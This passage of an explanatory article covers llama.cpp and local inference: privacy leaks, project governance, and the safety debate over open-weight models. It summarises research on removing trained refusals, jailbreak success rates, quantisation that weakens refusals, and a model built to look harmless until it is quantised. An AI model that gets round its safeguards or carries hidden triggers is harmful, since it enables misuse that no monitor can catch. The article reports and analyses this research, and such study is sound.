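In March 2026 Gerganov addressed a newer complaint, that local models often fail as coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. He blamed much of the trouble on the software around the model, which includes the agent program, the chat template, the code that builds the prompt, and llama.cpp itself. Different people develop these parts, and a small fault in any of them can make a good model look bad.

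This agrees with what forum members said about fragmented tools, and the Llama 3 conversion bug was a similar fault. But Gerganov has an interest in defending local models, and an agent can also fail because its model is small or compressed. Running the same weights uncompressed on the maker's own service would help separate the causes. If the agent works there, the fault is in the home software or the compression.

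### How private local models are

With local inference, no provider receives the prompt. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested whether the prompt stays private on the computer itself. They used four models with 4 to 14 billion weights, in Q4_K_M files. Each prompt contained a random code that existed nowhere else on the machine, and they then looked for that code in memory, saved files and what other users of the same server could see.

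Ibrahim and colleagues recovered prompts from memory after the model had finished answering, and treated this as a leak. The software makes several copies of the text while handling a request and does not erase them all. Clearing the memory removed many of these copies but not every one. Some programs built on llama.cpp also saved conversations to disk without encryption. Shariq Murtuza had reached a similar result in March 2026 in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, a study of Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp that found readable prompt histories in ordinary files. The study is written for police and other investigators, who can use these histories as evidence.

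Two further problems arise only when several people share a server. A flaw in llama.cpp let one logged-in user restore another user's saved conversation in all 200 trials. Response times also revealed whether somebody had already sent a prompt with the same beginning, even over a real long-distance connection. The researchers reported the flaws to the developers.

| Finding | One person on a home computer | Shared server |
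|---|---|---|
| Text remains in memory | Exposed to other programs in the same user account | Also affected |
| Conversations saved unencrypted | Exposed to anyone who can read the disk | Also affected |
| One user can restore another's conversation | Not affected | Affected |
| Response times reveal earlier prompts | Not affected | Affected |

For a home user, the saved conversations are probably the bigger concern. A malicious program that can read llama.cpp's memory can usually read the user's documents too, so the text left in memory adds little to the damage. A saved history can last for years, and a thief can read it on a stolen laptop unless the whole disk is encrypted. Deleting old chats and encrypting the disk would remove most of this risk.

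A home computer can act as a public server if someone opens it to the internet. On 4 July 2026 Ibrahim and colleagues found 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone could reach. By default, both programs accept connections only from the same computer, so whoever set up most of these machines had probably changed that setting. The scan does not show how many were in homes or what share of all users they represent. Ollama may have more exposed servers simply because it has more users, so the higher count does not prove that it is less secure.

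The GGUF loader did better. The researchers fed it more than 12 million damaged files over 24 hours, and none crashed it or loaded successfully. This is reassuring but doesn't prove the loader is safe, because the test covered only some possible faults and the threads that Lee and colleagues studied included an earlier security warning about GGUF. A tampered model can also load without errors.

### Who maintains llama.cpp

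In June 2023 Gerganov founded ggml.ai, a small company, to support work on ggml and llama.cpp. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross provided its initial funding. Volunteers continued to write much of the code, and one of the developers wrote on r/LocalLLaMA that the project was "chronically understaffed".

On 20 February 2026 Gerganov and his team joined Hugging Face, which already employed two of llama.cpp's main contributors. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) promised that the team would still spend all its time on llama.cpp and make its own technical decisions, and that the project would remain open source. Intelligibberish's *llama.cpp Joins Hugging Face* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, describes the reaction as mostly favourable. A few people objected that there had been no public discussion beforehand, or worried that the project would fall under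 US jurisdiction.

Version 1.0.0 followed on 13 November 2026. By then many other programs depended on llama.cpp, and its updates had often broken them. Bevenius and the rest of the team promised to change the first part of the version number whenever an update to llama.cpp or ggml is incompatible with programs built on the earlier version, even if developers only need to recompile those programs. The rule does not prevent such changes, but developers can spot them from the version number. A developer can stay on version 1 after version 2 appears, though probably without support for the newest models.

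Hugging Face now pays the maintainers, hosts most of the models and provides part of the computing for automated tests. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to a Chinese report on a US government inquiry into the deal (鲍, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*). The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

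Llama.cpp first became popular because it ran without Nvidia's hardware, so Nvidia has an obvious conflict of interest. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to all model makers and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it. Gerganov wrote that llama.cpp would continue to support every kind of hardware, and that Nvidia's engineers had been contributing to it for more than a year. But as the consultancy noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out, Nvidia made its commitments in a blog post, and Hugging Face's software library contacts Hugging Face's own site by default.

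Nvidia could weaken its rivals without breaking any of these promises. If the paid maintainers spent more time on Nvidia's chips, support for other hardware could slowly fall behind. There is no sign of this so far. The announcement of version 1.0.0, ten weeks after the deal, also thanked AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Arm and IBM for hardware support. Those companies can pay their own engineers to contribute.

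The MIT licence lets anyone copy the code and continue it under another name, as the developer of KoboldCpp did. GGUF files that people have already downloaded will keep working without Hugging Face. It would be much harder to replace the full-time maintainers who add support for new models within days, or the free hosting for millions of large files.

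## The safety dispute over models anyone can download, 2023 to 2026

The main safety objection is to publishing the weights of capable models, not to llama.cpp, which contains no model and runs whichever file the user supplies. A company can still keep its next model private, but withdrawing llama.cpp would change little, because its licence lets anyone keep copying the code and other programs can run the same weights. llama.cpp is still relevant to one part of the critics' case, because it made running a model in private much cheaper.

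### The case against publishing weights

The critics' argument has five steps:

1. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's trained refusals.
3. When a model runs on a private machine, no provider can notice misuse and stop it.
4. Cheap hardware and easy software let more people run models this way.
5. Models keep improving, so the harm one person could do with them keeps growing.

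Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a Senate subcommittee on technology, made an early version of this case in a U.S. Senate letter to Meta (2023), three months after LLaMA leaked. They wrote that anyone could use the model without oversight, and that companies could update and control centralised models in ways that were impossible with LLaMA. They also complained that LLaMA refused very little, and would write a note asking someone for money while pretending to be their son, which ChatGPT would not. The senators asked Meta questions and did not propose a ban, but Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, called the letter a threat to open source in the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

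The senators worried mostly about fraud, spam and malware. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release has large benefits, but argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release that way, at least at first.

Nobody seriously disputes that releasing a model is permanent. A developer can release a safer version later but cannot make anyone switch to it. Seger and colleagues argued that this weakens the comparison with open-source software, where outsiders find bugs and maintainers fix them. Faults in a model are harder to fix, and someone who wants the fault can keep the old file.

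Permanence also has value for users, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts it among the benefits of open weights. A developer can test the model before release. In August 2026 the Chinese lab Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such a delay helps only if the safeguards still work once other people have the weights.

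### Refusals and filtered training data

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. Some recent models rarely refuse even without such changes. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with dangerous uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, got more mixed results. GLM-5.2 helped to develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it may be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

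Attackers can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. A closed model's provider can respond by fixing the weakness or banning the account.

One way to address the problem of removable refusals is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back with further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered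 models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. The experiment also used fairly small models, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its training. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Filtering also offers no protection against models from developers who choose not to do it.

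### Misuse that no provider can see

A company that hosts a model can monitor requests, screen answers and ban users. AISI points out that nobody can impose these measures on every copy of a published model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, released that February, also concludes that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

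Many honest users want this same lack of oversight from local inference. Police who seize an offender's computer may still find saved conversations, but they need a suspect first, whereas a provider might have noticed the misuse as it happened.

Defenders of open weights also point out that outside researchers can examine a published model directly, without the maker's permission. Some of AISI's safety research depends on this. The U.S. Senate letter conceded that a larger community might find weaknesses and fix them. This is a good reason to publish weights for study, but a weaker answer to misuse, because researchers who find a dangerous ability in a published model cannot remove it from other people's copies.

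### What home computers add to the risk

llama.cpp and the programs built on it contributed most here, by making local inference cheap and easy. The usual reply is that cheap access also spreads power. The senators themselves warned that centralised AI could entrench the largest technology companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the work of a long-standing advocate of open software, gives examples of people whom a commercial provider would not serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Seger and colleagues thought other measures could achieve many of the benefits of openness, such as giving auditors special access and the public a say in how companies govern their models. Neither would help the farmers, who need a model on the phone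 itself. But a small model for diagnosing plants is not what the critics want to restrict, so the two sides disagree less about cases like this than their slogans suggest.

Home computers probably add little to the danger of the most capable open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, is far too big to run on one. Someone planning a serious attack could rent servers instead, and the models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. A home computer writing 25 tokens a second would need 46 days to produce 100 million, though the real time would be shorter because the model reads most of the tokens in such a run rather than writing them. Home inference is more useful for small jobs where the offender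 wants secrecy, such as writing scam messages or harassing someone.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months, so defenders have less time to prepare for each new ability than they would if the gap were years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index and counts the days since a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the measure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It also excludes models that companies have not released, so the gap to the most advanced private models is larger.

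The gap between open and closed models may be wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. In July, AISI had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months before. In a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulation had no people or software watching for intruders, as real networks do.

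In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far models that run on a home computer lag behind the best models of any kind. It considered only models that fit entirely on one high-end gaming card, and estimated that the best of them were 6 to 12 months behind. It assumed 0.54 bytes per weight, or about 4.3 bits, and set aside memory for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. These assumptions limited a card with 24 GB to models of about 28 billion weights, and one with 32 GB to about 40 billion.

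| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models on one gaming card, general ability | 6–12 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general ability | about 3 months |

The estimate for home hardware may be too low. Epoch AI notes that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. The gap was also longest (12.4 months) when people compared the models' answers and voted for the better one. The estimate is old, too, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings that runs to October 2026, has no newer figure for home hardware.

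The nearest thing to an update is a prediction in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to software engineers (Osman, 2026), that a single 32 GB gaming card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. If both are right, that ability will reach gaming computers around two years after it first appeared, much longer than Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months. Agents that work through long tasks also need more memory for the conversation than Epoch AI allowed.

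People draw opposite conclusions from the short gap between closed and open-weight models. AISI sees it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models have made it pointless to debate limiting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking skills. But a delay of several months is worth little unless defenders use it to repair software.

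### Evidence of harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. Under their framework, an analyst also considers existing defences and how easily society could adapt. The senators' example shows little marginal risk, since anybody can write a note asking for money without an AI. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier research on misuse had not made this comparison, so it could not show how much risk open weights added.

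The test has a weakness when models improve in small steps. Each release may add little to the ones before it, while ten together add a great deal. The result therefore depends on whether the analyst compares a new model with last month's or with a world that has no open-weight models.

The clearest documented harm comes from image generators, not from the text models that people run with llama.cpp. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images of child sexual abuse on one dark-web forum. Offenders could legally download the software and use it offline, where no provider could detect them. This case closely fits the critics' argument. The marginal risk is large because making such images used to take far more skill and time.

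The best-known case involving a text model was PromptLock, a ransomware prototype built by researchers at New York University. It used Ollama and an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to write its malicious code. The security company ESET announced its discovery in August 2025, and the researchers then explained that it was theirs. In July 2025, Ukraine's cyber-emergency team had reported a real attack with malware that used an open-weight Qwen model, and had linked it to Russian state hackers with moderate confidence. That malware contacted the model through Hugging Face's online service, so the attack misused open weights but not local inference. The shortage of confirmed local cases is only weak evidence of safety, since nobody keeps a record of what private computers generate.

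In autumn 2026, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The experiment was controlled and harmed nobody. It suggests that software makers need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, whatever happens to open weights.

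The evidence on biology is more reassuring but older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of those who could use both AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not significant. Only about four people in the AI group and five in the other completed the tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

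The trial also can't settle the question for later models. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model of December 2026 matches closed models from September 2026, which are about a year newer than those in the trial. The participants were beginners, and people with laboratory training might get more out of the same advice.

### Whether compression weakens safeguards

Most home users run compressed models, but developers usually test the originals. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), by Junyuan Hong and colleagues, compared the two on several measures of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models compressed to 4 bits did about as well as the originals, but those compressed to 3 bits did significantly worse. *Q-resafe* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at safety and found that several compression methods made chat models comply with harmful requests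 more often.

Neither study tested llama.cpp's K-quants, so they do not show how often a Q4_K_M model refuses requests compared with the original. The drop at 3 bits resembles the one Kurt found in maths and general knowledge, so a heavily compressed model that refuses less may also be less able to help with difficult tasks.

Deliberate tampering is a separate danger, since Egashira and colleagues showed that a model can look harmless until a user quantises it.

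### What the law says about open weights

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, reported that there was too little evidence to justify restricting models with widely available weights, but it did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks and be ready to act. The best open-weight models have since become far more capable, so the report is a poor guide to present risks.

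The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Makers who publish the weights under a free and open licence are exempt from some duties to document their models. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Makers of these models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exemption also does not cover models whose licences restrict commercial use or limit the number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does.

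Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, someone who modifies a model counts as its maker only if the change uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Quantisation uses a tiny fraction of that, so volunteers who upload GGUF files should not take on a maker's duties. The Act's rules for users do not apply to people who run a model for purely personal purposes.

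California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and has no exemption for open weights. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model.

Congress may go further. In the summer of 2026 Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla. By December there were three major bills on advanced AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to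 others.

If these rules covered open weights, MONITOR's approval requirement would affect them more than a power to intervene later. A regulator can order a company to switch off a hosted model at any time, but it can effectively block open weights only before publication. Liability would also be a greater risk for open-weight developers, because they cannot repair the copies people already have. An American law could stop Amazon from publishing a successor to Ergo, but not a Chinese lab from publishing the next Kimi.
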